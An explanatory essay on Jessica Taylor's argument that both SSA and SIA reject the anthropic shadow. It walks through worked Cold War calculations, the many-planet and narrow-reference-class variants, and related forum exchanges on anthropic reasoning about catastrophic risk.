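# Jessica Taylor's "SSA Rejects Anthropic Shadow, Too" and What Survival Tells Us About Catastrophic Risk

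## The anthropic shadow and the two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, which might suggest that the danger was smaller than it looked. Some people object that survivors can learn little or nothing from having survived, because if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to notice. On this view, observers underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented their own existence, a bias called the *anthropic shadow*. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the objection in "SSA Rejects Anthropic Shadow, Too", a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. She analyzed a simplified Cold War under the two standard rules for reasoning about one's own existence and found that under both, survival is strong evidence that the risk was low.

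The dispute is about how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. In Bayesian statistics, the prior is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. If a safe and a dangerous Cold War seemed equally probable at the start, and survival was nine times as probable in the safe one, the posterior odds are 9:1 in favor of safety. If survival teaches us nothing about which one occurred, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1:1.

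### The 2010 paper

A fisherman whose net lets through every fish under six inches cannot conclude from his catch that the pond holds no small fish. Bostrom (2002) uses this example in *Anthropic Bias* to introduce observation selection effects, the biases that arise because every observation needs an observer in a position to make it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) applied the idea to catastrophes in *Anthropic Shadow*.

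Their simplest model has a single event. Over some stretch of the past a catastrophe had probability P, and if it struck, humanity had probability Q of surviving. Our present existence is certain if nothing happened and has probability Q if something did. Bayes's formula then gives the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that we are here:

P(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

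Whenever Q is below 1 (and P is neither 0 nor 1), this comes out smaller than P. Dividing P by it gives what the authors call the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

Ćirković and colleagues illustrate the anthropic shadow with an eruption on the scale of Toba, the Sumatran volcano that may have cut the human population to about a thousand people 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption had an even chance of occurring in a million years of human evolution (P = 0.5), and humanity had a one in ten chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1). Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption and 5 have an eruption that humanity survives. Survivors therefore have an eruption in their past in 5 cases out of 55, or about 9%, and the true 50% is 5.5 times as high. They conclude that the actual probability is 5.5 times our initial estimate. However, the 9% is the probability that an eruption lies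 in our past when P is already known, not an estimate of P.

As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues infer that a probability estimated from history is completely unreliable when nobody could survive the event (Q = 0). Their main example is a collapse of the quantum vacuum, which some physicists had feared a particle collider might trigger. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued in 1983 that colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at much higher energies for some 4.5 billion years, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this record is worthless as evidence because nobody could have observed a different one. They do accept an argument that avoids this problem. If events that sterilize planets were frequent, observers should mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. Max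 Tegmark and Bostrom had used this argument to put the rate of such collapses within the volume of the Milky Way below one in a billion per year.

Most of the paper concerns natural hazards such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. The "shadow" is the region in a diagram of severity against time where very large and very recent events would lie. No geologist will ever find the crater of a 100-kilometer asteroid that struck within the last million years, and its absence does not show that such asteroids are rare. The authors expect the bias where a hazard could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, its rate is uncertain, and estimates of that rate rest largely on the Earth's own record. Nuclear war appears only as an example in two lists of existential risks, and the authors remark that we can seldom learn much about man-made hazards from the statistics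 of deep history. They mention neither of the two rules that Taylor uses, so anyone who extends their argument to the Cold War has to supply a rule.

A second model in the paper covers a series of hazards. There are N occasions on which a disaster could strike. It strikes each time with probability α, and each disaster is lethal with probability β. The probability that observers survive and find k disasters in their record is

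C(N, k) · α^k · (1 − α)^(N−k) · (1 − β)^k

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k occasions out of N. The authors treat all values of α and β as equally probable beforehand and turn this expression into a posterior. (The normalizing factor in their printed posterior is upside down; it should be (1 + k)(1 + N), not one divided by that.) An empty record leaves every value of β as credible as before, while each disaster that people have survived makes high lethality less credible. But an empty record does lower α. With four occasions and no disasters, its average value falls from one half to one sixth, and it falls just as far if one assumes that every disaster would have been lethal. This sits awkwardly with the authors' conclusion about Q = 0, for here survival alone counts as evidence about an event that nobody could have survived.

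### Two claims under one name

The name "anthropic shadow" is used for two different claims. The underestimate claim, which is the main claim of the 2010 paper, is that past frequencies of potentially fatal events are systematically lower than their true rates. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, compares this alleged bias to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its surviving members. The no-update claim, which Taylor tests, is the stronger claim that our survival is no evidence about how high the risk was.

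The Toba example shows how the first can hold without the second. Eruptions appear in only 9% of survivors' records, though the true rate is 50%. But only 55 histories in 100 have any survivors, and all 100 would if an eruption were impossible. By ordinary counting, survival therefore favors the harmless hypothesis by 100 to 55, and the shortage of eruptions in the record doesn't cancel that.

Taylor opens her post with two popular statements of the shadow. One goes back to Yudkowsky's *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?* (2008), written just after a mechanical fault stopped the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Yudkowsky reported that "many commenters" said that if the collider had worked, it would have destroyed the world and we would not be here. He thought the remark premature, since the collider probably would not have started collisions yet, but he asked how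 many failures it would take before one should believe it.

Z. M. Davis worked out an answer in a comment under the post. Davis began with odds of a billion to one against a deadly collider and put the chance of an ordinary breakdown at one in five. Davis reasoned that if the collider is deadly, the chance of observing a breakdown is nearly one, since nobody survives to observe the machine working. Each failure then multiplies the odds of danger by five, and thirteen failures bring them past even. This result depends on the "nearly one". A deadly collider need not break down more often than a harmless one, and the figure rises only because Davis leaves out the histories in which everyone died.

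The no-update claim about the Cold War makes the same omission. It leaves out the worlds without survivors, which makes survival certain however dangerous the period was. Taylor's second statement of the claim is that we could have blown up the human race in the 1960s in 99% of all possible worlds, and you would still have been born in one of the others. Jeff Kaufman gives a more careful version in *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, in which a demon flips a coin and kills everyone on tails, so people only ever see heads. Kaufman adds that the analogy is imperfect because a failure of mutual assured destruction (MAD) would have killed billions but still left many people alive. On his account, we over-sample the peaceful outcome only by the ratio of today's population to the population that would have existed after a war.

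Five of the seven people whom Stuart Armstrong, in *Anthropics made easy?*, asked about the Cold War gave what he considers the wrong answer. He thinks a true sentence misled them: if we are having this conversation, humanity survived, no matter how dangerous the Cold War was. In symbols, P(survival | conversation) = 1, whether the period was safe or not. But the question was about a different probability:

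P(safe | survival) = P(safe) × P(survival | safe) / P(survival)

Survival is more probable in a safe Cold War than on average, so the fraction is above 1 and the probability of safety goes up.

That is right, but a defender of the shadow could reply that the probability of survival is 1 for someone who could never have observed the alternative, so Armstrong is wrong to put a lower number into the formula. Answering this requires a rule for what an observer should have expected to find before looking.

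### SSA and SIA

There are two standard rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Both use a distinction between a world, which is one inhabited planet and its history, and a universe, which may contain one world or many.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which Bostrom develops at length, you reason as if a universe were first selected according to its prior probability, and you were then selected at random from the observers in it. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were selected at random from all possible observers, so universes with more observers get more weight. If two universes are equally probable and one has twice as many people, then before you consider other evidence, you are twice as likely to be in the more populous one under SIA, but equally likely to be in either under SSA.

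Taylor shows the difference with the Doomsday Argument. Suppose that there will be either 1 billion humans in all or 1 trillion, with equal prior probability, and that everyone knows their own place in the order of births. You are number 45,639,104. If there are only a billion humans, the chance of being that particular person is one in a billion, and if there are a trillion it is one in a trillion. Your number is therefore 1000 times more probable on the smaller total. (It makes no difference if you learn only that you are somewhere among the first billion. That is certain on the smaller total and has a chance of one in a thousand on the larger, so the ratio is the same.)

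| Odds of 1 billion against 1 trillion | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you learn your number | 1:1 | 1:1000 |
| Likelihood ratio from your number | 1000:1 | 1000:1 |
| After you learn your number | 1000:1 | 1:1 |

Someone who follows SSA accepts the Doomsday Argument, which treats an early place in the order of births as evidence that few people will ever live. They end up nearly certain that the total will be small, and so that humanity has little time left. Someone who follows SIA starts out strongly favoring a larger total, and the evidence from their birth number exactly cancels this.

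Taylor accepts that both rules have strange consequences. Many people find the SSA result absurd, and SIA requires favoring theories with huge populations merely because their populations are huge. She argues for using the rules anyway because an explicit rule lets people reason consistently across problems, which she thinks defenders of the shadow tend not to do.

SSA also leaves open which observers count. It treats you as a random draw from a set called your reference class, which might be all humans, all thinking beings, or only people who have heard of nuclear weapons. The choice can change the answer. Armstrong points out that a man who counts himself among males should expect males to die out sooner than females, while a woman who reasons the same way should expect the reverse. Toby Crisford reports in *Against Anthropic Shadow* that Bostrom respects an anthropic conclusion only if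 it is fairly robust to the choice of class, and rejects the Doomsday Argument because it is not. SIA largely avoids this problem because a larger class raises a universe's weight and lowers your chance of being any one member of the class by the same factor.

### Why SSA seemed to support the shadow

Under SIA, the no-update claim should fail because universes in which people tend to destroy themselves contain fewer people and so start with less weight. SSA does not weight universes by population. A follower of SSA who finds that he exists learns only that there is at least one observer, which was already certain if people lived before the Cold War in every possible universe. SSA therefore seems to leave the estimated risk unchanged.

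Taylor had been arguing against the anthropic shadow by imagining large universes with 100 low-risk worlds and 100 high-risk worlds, where most of the people alive after a cold war live on the low-risk ones. She at first assumed that SSA would support the shadow in a universe with only one world. A LessWrong commenter who favored SIA went further in 2010, saying that one could accept the shadow whatever type of anthropic reasoning one used.

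In a well-known example, Bostrom argues that the existence of intelligent life on Earth does not show that such life arises easily, because observers will always find themselves on a planet that produced intelligent life, however few such planets there are. Replacing "produced intelligent life" with "survived its cold war" gives something very close to the no-update claim. But Bostrom's argument applies only if intelligent life would have arisen somewhere under both hypotheses, that it arises easily and that it arises rarely. If one hypothesis makes it improbable that life would arise anywhere, our existence counts against that hypothesis.

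In a universe with one world, nothing guarantees that there will be survivors, and if the risk was high there probably are none. The people who lived before the Cold War still exist in that case, so under SSA you can be treated as a random draw from the observers who exist, but none of them is looking back on the Cold War. Taylor realized that she had been reasoning about SSA incorrectly. Under SSA, you learn almost nothing from finding that you exist, but finding that you live after the Cold War is further evidence about the risk.

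## Taylor's Cold War calculation, step by step

The strength of that evidence depends on the possible histories and on how many people would have lived in each. *SSA Rejects Anthropic Shadow, Too* calculates it for a hypothetical Cold War with round numbers. Toby Crisford and Christopher King had already criticized the anthropic shadow. Taylor adds an explicit calculation under both SSA and SIA for a universe with only one world, the case in which SSA had seemed to support the shadow.

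Her method works for any problem of this kind:

1. List the possible universes and their prior probabilities. If chance could turn out in several ways, each way is a separate universe.
2. State how many people live in each universe, and how many of them would see what you see.
3. Weight the universes. Under SSA, the weight is the prior probability. Under SIA, it is the prior probability times the number of people.
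4. Strike out every universe in which nobody sees what you see. Multiply the weight of each of the others by the share of its people who do.
5. Renormalize, which means dividing each weight by the total so that they add up to 1.

### The possible universes and their weights

Taylor starts with four equally likely types of universe, in which latent risk is either high or low and a Cold War either happens or doesn't. Latent risk is the chance that a dangerous situation, if it arose, would end in extinction. Taylor sets it at 99% when high and 10% when low. It might depend on how prone people are to conflict, or on the social systems of the rival powers. A universe can therefore have a high latent risk even if no Cold War happens.

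Each of the two types with a Cold War splits in two, because humanity may or may not survive, which makes six universes in total. For example, the universe with high risk, a Cold War and extinction has a prior probability of 1/4 × 99%, or 24.75%.

One billion people live before the Cold War and another billion live after it, unless everyone has died. Taylor leaves out the people who live during the Cold War to keep the numbers simple. Universes without a Cold War also have 2 billion people.

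| Latent risk | What happens | People | SSA weight (prior) | SIA weight | SIA weight, renormalized | Share of people living after a Cold War |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Cold War, extinction | 1 billion | 0.2475 | 0.12375 | 14.33% | 0 |
| High | Cold War, survival | 2 billion | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.29% | 1/2 |
| Low | Cold War, extinction | 1 billion | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 1.45% | 0 |
| Low | Cold War, survival | 2 billion | 0.225 | 0.225 | 26.05% | 1/2 |
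| High | No Cold War | 2 billion | 0.25 | 0.25 | 28.94% | 0 |
| Low | No Cold War | 2 billion | 0.25 | 0.25 | 28.94% | 0 |

In the SIA column, a universe of 2 billion people keeps its full prior and a universe of 1 billion keeps half of its prior. Only the proportions between these values affect the result.

Under SSA, the three high-risk rows add up to 50%, the same as before counting people. Under SIA, they add up to 0.37625 out of a total of 0.86375, or 43.6%. The SIA figure is lower because extinction happens mostly in high-risk universes, and universes where humanity dies out early have fewer people.

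### What survival adds

Suppose you now learn that you live after a Cold War. This rules out both universes that ended in extinction and both that never had a Cold War. Two remain, with weights of 0.0025 (high risk) and 0.225 (low risk) under both SSA and SIA. Half the people in each live after the Cold War, so step 4 halves both weights without changing their ratio. The odds are 90:1 in favor of low risk, so the probability of high risk is 1/91, or about 1.1%.

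| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of high risk before the evidence | 50% | 43.6% |
| Odds of low against high risk before the evidence | 1:1 | 1.30:1 |
| Likelihood ratio in favor of low risk | 90 | 69.5 |
| Odds of low against high risk afterwards | 90:1 | 90:1 |
| Probability of high risk afterwards | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Someone who follows SIA learns less from surviving, having already leaned towards low risk. (Taylor writes that the likelihood ratios are the same under both rules. That is true when one compares two single universes, but each hypothesis about the risk covers three universes, and the rules mix those three in different proportions.)

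The calculation also answers the defense of the anthropic shadow that survival was certain for anyone able to ask about it. Under SSA, you could have been one of the billion people who lived before the Cold War. If the latent risk was high and a Cold War happened, the chance of finding yourself after it was 1% × 1/2, or 0.5%. If the latent risk was low, the chance was 90% × 1/2, or 45%. The ratio is again 90, the same as the ratio of survival chances used in Armstrong's formula in *Anthropics made easy?*. This answer assumes that the people who lived earlier belong to your reference class, and a narrower class can change the result.

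The same table supports the no-update claim only if one renormalizes the high-risk and low-risk universes separately. Doing so would drop the 99% of high-risk Cold Wars that killed everyone and give the surviving 1% as much weight as the surviving 90% of low-risk ones. Neither SSA nor SIA includes such a step.

It makes a large practical difference. Suppose that people in this model face a second Cold War with the same latent risk as the first. If they still give high and low risk equal probability, they should put the chance of extinction at 54.5%. With Taylor's posterior it is about 11%. (This sets aside the Doomsday Argument, which SSA would bring in once the model included later generations.)

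### When the two rules agree

The agreement does not depend on the numbers in the example. Taylor points out that the final odds combine four of them: the prior probabilities of the two types with a Cold War, and the chance of survival in each. Both rules combine these in exactly the same way:

odds of low against high risk = (prior of low-risk type × its chance of survival) / (prior of high-risk type × its chance of survival)

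The strength of the evidence depends on which two risks are compared. Taylor gets 90:1 because she compares a 99% risk of extinction with a 10% risk. If the risks were 30% and 10%, the odds would be 90:70, or about 1.3:1, and survival would be weak evidence for the lower risk. In her model, survival favors the lower risk whenever the two differ. Her example refutes the claim that survival is no evidence at all, but it does not show how dangerous the real Cold War was.

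The size of the post-war population doesn't change the final odds either. In reply to a reader, Taylor suggested raising it from 1 billion to 5 billion. SIA's starting probability of high risk is then 38% instead of 43.6%, because universes that end early now have only a sixth as many people as the others, but both rules still give final odds of 90:1.

A little algebra shows why. Let p be the prior probability of a universe, N the number of people in it, and n the number of them who see what you see. Before renormalizing, the posterior weights are:

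- SSA: p × n/N
- SIA: p × N × n/N = p × n

The SSA and SIA weights differ only by the factor N. If every universe that remains after the evidence has the same population, N is the same for all of them and cancels when the weights are renormalized. This gives Taylor's general condition that SSA and SIA disagree only when universes that are still possible have different populations. In her example, survival rules out exactly the universes with 1 billion people, and both remaining universes have 2 billion.

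People who live before the Cold War don't have this evidence, and for them SIA and SSA disagree. All six universes are still possible, some with 1 billion people and some with 2 billion. Under SIA, they assign high latent risk a probability of 50%. Under SSA, they assign it 58.7%, because finding yourself among the first billion is more likely if there is never a second billion. This is a small version of the Doomsday Argument. It no longer affects the result after the Cold War, when everyone knows that the second billion exists.

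SSA and SIA disagree about the risk only if the population varies with it. If chance made some surviving universes larger than others, equally often at both levels of risk, SSA and SIA would disagree about the size of the universe but not about the risk. Suppose instead that safer societies also grow faster, so that 3 billion people live after a low-risk Cold War and only 1 billion after a high-risk one. The final odds in favor of low risk are then 135:1 under SSA and 270:1 under SIA. Universes with many inhabited planets can produce a similar disagreement, since the number of planets that survive affects the total population.

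### The challenge to defenders of the shadow

Someone could accept this arithmetic and still conclude that SSA and SIA are both wrong. Taylor asks anyone who does to state their own rule in enough detail that others can apply it to any hypothetical scenario. Even SSA and SIA have strange consequences, so a rule that gives the desired answer about the Cold War may do worse elsewhere, and nobody can check this until the rule is explicit.

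This demand is fair, though it doesn't prove that no such rule exists. It does block the common practice of invoking observer selection for catastrophes and using ordinary probability for everything else. A defender who says survivors must ignore their survival must also say what else people must ignore because they could not have observed the alternative.

### The missing ruins

Taylor credits Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute where she worked, with a separate objection. A nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, and the survivors would rebuild. If high-risk worlds are common, most people in them should therefore live after a nuclear war and find evidence of the mass deaths, for which Vassar mentions the fossil record as one source.

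Suppose that 1 billion people live after the Cold War if there is no nuclear war, and half a billion if there is one. Suppose also that the earlier figures of 99% for a high-risk Cold War and 10% for a low-risk one are now the chances of nuclear war instead of extinction. Out of 100 high-risk Cold Wars, 99 are followed by half a billion people each and one by a billion. About 98% of the people who live after a high-risk Cold War therefore have a nuclear war in their past, compared with only about 5% after a low-risk one.

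Someone who takes their own existence for granted can still learn from the absence of ruins. About 95% of people living after a Cold War would see no ruins if the risk was low, compared with 2% if it was high, so seeing none favors low risk by a likelihood ratio of about 48. The ratio of populations that Kaufman uses in *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* is only 2 in this example, far too small to keep people from detecting a 99% chance of war.

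Vassar's objection depends on how many people would survive a nuclear war and how well they would recover. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided over the effects on the climate, so the size of the later population is uncertain. But even if only 100 million people lived after each nuclear war, about 91% of the people who live after a high-risk Cold War would have a nuclear war in their past. The objection does not apply to catastrophes that nobody could survive, such as a collapse of the quantum vacuum, which Taylor's main argument also covers.

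### Probability pumping and time travel

The main result doesn't depend on Vassar's objection or on the rest of the post, which discusses *probability pumping*. This is the idea that if observers only ever find themselves in histories where they survived, they might be able to use fatal outcomes to steer chance events. Yudkowsky raised the possibility in his post about the Large Hadron Collider. He asked whether, after a hundred failures in a row, you would support keeping the machine ready and firing it only in the event of nuclear terrorism or a global economic crash. If firing it destroyed the world, survivors would only find themselves in histories where neither disaster had happened.

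A commenter called Yvain explained the flaw in such a plan using an example of ten histories, one of which will suffer a terrorist attack. Firing the collider after the attack kills everyone in that history and does nothing for the other nine, which were never going to be attacked. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, compared the plan to shooting yourself in the head when someone steps on your foot, to make sore feet less likely.

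Taylor considers the collider case largely similar to the Cold War and does not calculate it separately. If a breakdown is equally likely whether or not the collider is deadly, the five steps give a likelihood ratio of 1, so the thirteen failures in Davis's argument do not change the odds that the collider is deadly.

Taylor then looks at a model in which later events do affect the probability of earlier ones. It comes from Yudkowsky's *Causal Universes* (2012), which discusses the Time-Turners in the Harry Potter novels, devices that send people back in time without changing the past. A computer could simulate such a world by going through every possible history and keeping only those in which whatever arrives from the future matches what people later send back. It could not simulate the world moment by moment, because the present would depend on a future it had not yet calculated.

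Taylor's example uses an ordinary coin. If it lands tails, nothing happens. If it lands heads, someone receives 10 bits (ten zeros or ones) from the future and later sends them back unchanged. There is one consistent history with tails and 1,024 with heads, one for each possible string of 10 bits. All of these histories have equal weight, so the coin lands heads about 99.9% of the time. If the person reversed every bit before sending them back, no history with heads would be consistent, and the coin would always land tails. Taylor suggests that this could explain why we see no Time-Turners even if physics allows them, because any careless use would give the whole history a weight of zero.

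SSA has a milder version of the same oddity. In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, billions of people will descend from them. Being the first two of those billions would be an extraordinary coincidence, so under SSA they should expect not to have a child. If they firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer walks past their cave, they should expect to see the deer. Like the 58.7% for people before the Cold War, this result comes from not knowing how many people will live later.

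### Taylor's doubts about both rules

Taylor does not regard SSA or SIA as final. Her doubts matter more to the main result than the time travel does, because a better theory might not give odds of 90:1. They concern the calculation's starting point, a list of possible universes. The list describes reality from no particular point of view, but the person using it has one. Under SSA, you learn nothing from finding that you exist, so your own prior should match the prior for universes. Taylor finds this less convincing once the two points of view are separated. Even under SSA, nobody can observe an empty universe, so you learn at least that the universe is not empty when you find that you exist.

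Taylor also has difficulty with the simulation hypothesis, the idea that we may be living in a computer simulation. If technological civilizations typically run many simulations of their own past, most people who seem to live at our stage of history are in one. SIA implies this directly, and SSA implies it if the universe is large enough for at least one civilization to run many simulations. Taylor considers the practical reply that people who really live at this stage have more influence over the future and more use for money, so it makes sense to bet on being one of them. But on that reasoning, the probability you assign to a fact about yourself depends on how much your actions matter. She is not sure how to resolve this and says a more unified theory seems important.

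## Assumptions that bring a shadow back: many planets and narrow reference classes

Taylor's calculation assumes that the universe has only one inhabited planet and that you might have been anyone on it. A defender of the shadow can dispute either assumption. Changing both can leave survivors with exactly the same estimate of catastrophic risk as they had before the Cold War.

### Many planets with the same latent risk

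A commenter on Taylor's post described assumptions that would produce a shadow, though he ultimately disagrees with the shadow argument. In his example, many inhabited planets all go through a Cold War. The latent risk is either high on every planet or low on every planet, and you don't know which. Each planet's people then survive or die by chance, independently of the other planets. If there are enough planets, some people will survive under either hypothesis, as in Bostrom's argument about the origin of intelligent life.

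Taylor first replied that SSA and SIA agree if enough planets exist. The commenter answered that this holds only if high-risk and low-risk planets exist in the same universe. Taylor then illustrated the commenter's version with 100 planets, of which 99 perish if the risk is high and 10 if it is low.

Taylor first put the chance of living after the Cold War at 0.5% if risk was high and 45% if it was low, which are the right figures for a universe with one planet. A commenter replaced them with 1/101 and 10/110, but 10 is the number of low-risk planets that perish, and the calculation needs the number that survive. Taylor corrected the commenter's second figure to 90/190.

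Each planet has 1 billion people before the Cold War, and each surviving planet has another billion after it. A high-risk universe therefore has 100 billion people before and 1 billion after, so 1 in 101 people lives after the Cold War. A low-risk universe has 100 billion before and 90 billion after, so the share is 90 in 190. The corrected likelihood ratio is 47.8 in favor of low risk. Under SSA, this moves the odds from 1:1 to 47.8:1, which puts the probability of high risk at about 2%.

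Under SIA the likelihood ratio is the same, but the odds start at 190:101, or 1.88:1, because the low-risk universe has more people. Multiplying 1.88 by 47.8 gives final odds of 90:1, as in the one-world case.

Taylor concluded that SSA and SIA differ only in their priors. The commenter accepted this, but replied that SSA still ends with a higher probability of high risk than SIA does, which he thought was what the shadow is about. If Taylor was only disputing the size of the update, he thought she should say so. She answered that she also disputes the conclusion that defenders of the shadow reach, since both SSA and SIA make low risk overwhelmingly likely. With these numbers, she is right to reject the no-update claim, since 2% is far from 50%. But the commenter had found a case where SSA and SIA give different probabilities of high risk even after the Cold War.

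### Counting only the people who live after the danger

The commenter's recipe has an optional step that makes the shadow complete. If you live after nuclear war became possible, you count only people who also live after that point. In Taylor's model, nobody lives during the Cold War, so these are the people who live after it. Everyone in this reference class is a survivor, whether the risk was high or low. Finding that you are one is therefore no evidence about the risk, and under SSA the probability of high risk stays at 50%. It is no evidence under SIA either, but SIA starts by giving a low-risk universe 90 times the weight because it has 90 times as many members of the class.

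The table gives a survivor's probability that latent risk is high, using an even prior and Taylor's risks of 99% and 10%.

| Inhabited planets | Who counts | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Everyone | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| One | Only people after the Cold War | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Many, all with the same latent risk | Everyone | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Many, all with the same latent risk | Only people after the Cold War | 50% | 1.1% |
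| Many, half high-risk and half low-risk | Either group | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The narrow class has no effect when there is only one planet. A universe in which everyone died has no members of the class, so you could not have been drawn from it, and SSA leaves it out. That removes 99% of the high-risk cases and only 10% of the low-risk ones. With N planets that share the same risk, SSA leaves out only universes in which all N perish:

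P(high risk | survival) = (1 − 0.99^N) / [(1 − 0.99^N) + (1 − 0.1^N)]

This comes to 8.7% for 10 planets, 39% for 100 and 49.8% for 500. In this example, a complete shadow therefore requires hundreds of planets, and it requires more if the high risk is closer to certain extinction.

When high-risk and low-risk planets exist in the same universe, you can be uncertain which kind you live on. If 1 of 100 high-risk planets and 90 of 100 low-risk planets survive, a random survivor is on a low-risk planet with odds of 90:1. SIA doesn't change these odds, because it gives more weight to universes with more people and there is only one kind of universe to consider. Counting the people who died doesn't change the comparison among survivors either.

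One formula covers all the cases with many planets. Let N_high and N_low be the number of people in the reference class if the risk is high and if it is low. Then

SSA odds of low risk = SIA odds of low risk × N_high / N_low

The odds are 90 × 101/190 ≈ 47.8 if we count everyone and 90 × 1/90 = 1 if we count only survivors. If both kinds of planet share a universe, they form a single population, so the factor is 1 and the odds stay at 90.

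The formula also shows that a broad class does not always prevent a shadow. If 10 billion people had lived on each planet before the Cold War instead of 1 billion, the SSA odds would be 83:1, close to the SIA result. But if 1,000 billion people live on each surviving planet afterwards, nearly everyone in either universe lives after the Cold War. Learning that you do is then almost no evidence about the risk, and SSA puts the probability of high risk at about 48%. The result depends on how strongly the risk affects the number of people in the class.

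### Objections to the narrow class

Taylor called the narrow class an odd choice. She pointed out that a class that depends on when you live cancels the Doomsday Argument, usually considered a consequence of SSA. Such a class also treats similar dangers differently. Suppose that people whose reference class includes only those living after the first Cold War go through a second one with the same latent risk. If each surviving planet again has another billion people, surviving the second war cuts their probability of high risk from 50% to 2%, although surviving the first left it at 50%. To keep the shadow, they would have to narrow the class again after every danger.

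The commenter agreed that this is very strange and said he had always found SSA's unspecified reference classes suspicious. But he noted that Bostrom often discusses time-dependent classes and often says the Doomsday Argument works only with certain classes. Someone who accepts SSA can therefore choose a time-dependent class without violating SSA.

Toby Crisford had found the same two conditions a year earlier. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, which he labeled "extremely uncertain", he looked for assumptions that would make the 2010 argument work. One combination that worked was a very large number of inhabited planets and a reference class of observers at our own stage of history. For a catastrophe that would destroy a whole universe, there would have to be many universes. He had no great objection to assuming many planets, but considered the reference class very problematic.

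Crisford's main complaint is that nobody can say what "our stage" means outside a simplified model. The reference class has to include observers on other planets, so human dates can't define it. It might consist of observers living 4.5 billion years into their planet's development, 3.7 billion years into the development of life, or 100,000 years into the use of language. Crisford concludes that, by Bostrom's test of robustness, the shadow deserves the same suspicion as the Doomsday Argument, though the shadow needs a very exclusive class and the Doomsday Argument a very inclusive one.

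Crisford also examined broader reference classes. He found that survival is then evidence against a high rate of catastrophe, as usual, but the Doomsday Argument supports one. The Doomsday Argument can outweigh the evidence from survival and raise the estimated risk, and it nearly does in the example with 1,000 billion later people. Crisford does not think this effect should be called an anthropic shadow.

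His other way of bringing the shadow back requires neither many planets nor a narrow reference class. It adopts the rule that one's own existence, as long as it was possible, is never surprising and so never evidence. In Taylor's table, this amounts to renormalizing the high-risk and low-risk universes separately. Crisford objects to the rule with an example involving two guns. He also argues that it would undermine a common explanation of why the Earth suits life so well, which is that there are a great many planets and observers can only arise on suitable ones. If our existence were never surprising, there would be nothing to explain even if the Earth were the only planet. For the same reason, physical constants that seem finely tuned for life would be no evidence for other universes.

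A commenter named Jonas Moss at first defended the rule, arguing that someone who can only ever see the histories with survivors should calculate with those histories alone. After a discussion with Crisford, Moss withdrew the argument and came to see the rule as incoherent, because people who follow it treat their survival as certain when they estimate the risk but as uncertain when they decide whether to face it again.

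### A remnant of the Doomsday Argument

When there are many similar planets and everyone is counted, SSA still gives a somewhat higher risk than SIA, 2% against 1.1%. A 2024 exchange on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, explains where such gaps come from. Under a post about Thomas's paper against the shadow, the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether the paper simply relied on SIA. Philip Trammell, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, said it did not and gave an example.

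In his example, a supervolcano might kill everyone at the end of any year. The annual risk is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal prior probability. The world lasts three years at most, with one observer in each, and you find yourself in year 2. Under SSA, the chance of this is

- 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 5/24 if the risk is 1/2
- 9/100 × 1/2 + 81/100 × 1/3 = 63/200 if the risk is 1/10

Each line starts with the histories that end after year 2, in which one of the two observers lives in year 2. It then adds the histories that last all three years, in which one of the three observers lives in year 2. The higher risk therefore has a probability of 125/314, or about 0.40. SIA compares only the chances that anyone is alive in year 2, which are 1/2 under the higher risk and 9/10 under the lower, and gives 5/14, or about 0.36.

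Survival lowers the probability of the higher risk from 0.5 under both rules, but the results differ even though there is only one planet. Trammell traced this to the possible third year. When he shortened the world to two years at most, both rules gave 5/14. (In his SSA line for this case, the overall probability of being in year 2 appears as 4/5. It should be 7/20, and the result of 5/14 is correct.)

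Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that the gap between SSA and SIA returns with two planets, even if neither can last more than two years. If both planets have the same annual risk and you are alive on one of them in year 2, SSA gives 0.385 and SIA gives 0.357. He added that more planets would widen the gap somewhat, but never make it very large unless the reference class were also narrowed. With everyone in the reference class, the SSA figure approaches 0.413 as planets are added. He also confirmed that the gap vanishes if each planet has its own independent chance of being high-risk, because you then learn nothing about your own planet from the number of people elsewhere.

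Trammell answered by comparing what people should believe in year 1 with what they should believe in year 2. To simplify the arithmetic, he set the risk at either 50% or zero. The probabilities that there is a risk are then as follows.

| | SSA, one planet | SSA, two planets | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| In year 1 | 60% | 58.6% | 50% |
| In year 2 | 33.3% | 36.8% | 33.3% |

(Trammell gives 5/8 instead of 58.6% for two planets in year 1, but his own expression works out to 17/29.)

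SSA starts with a higher estimate of the risk because of the Doomsday Argument. Someone in year 1 has reason to suspect that year 2 will have few people or none. With one planet, reaching year 2 settles how many people there are and removes the suspicion. With two planets, the people on the other one may have died, so the total is still uncertain and some of the suspicion remains.

SSA does not make people learn less from surviving. By ordinary reasoning, surviving what may have been a 50% danger doubles the odds that there was no danger. SIA also doubles them, while SSA multiplies them by 3 with one planet and by about 2.4 with two. The same is true in Taylor's example with many similar planets. Before the Cold War, people should assign high risk a probability of 65% under SSA and 50% under SIA. Survival then multiplies the odds of low risk by 90 under both.

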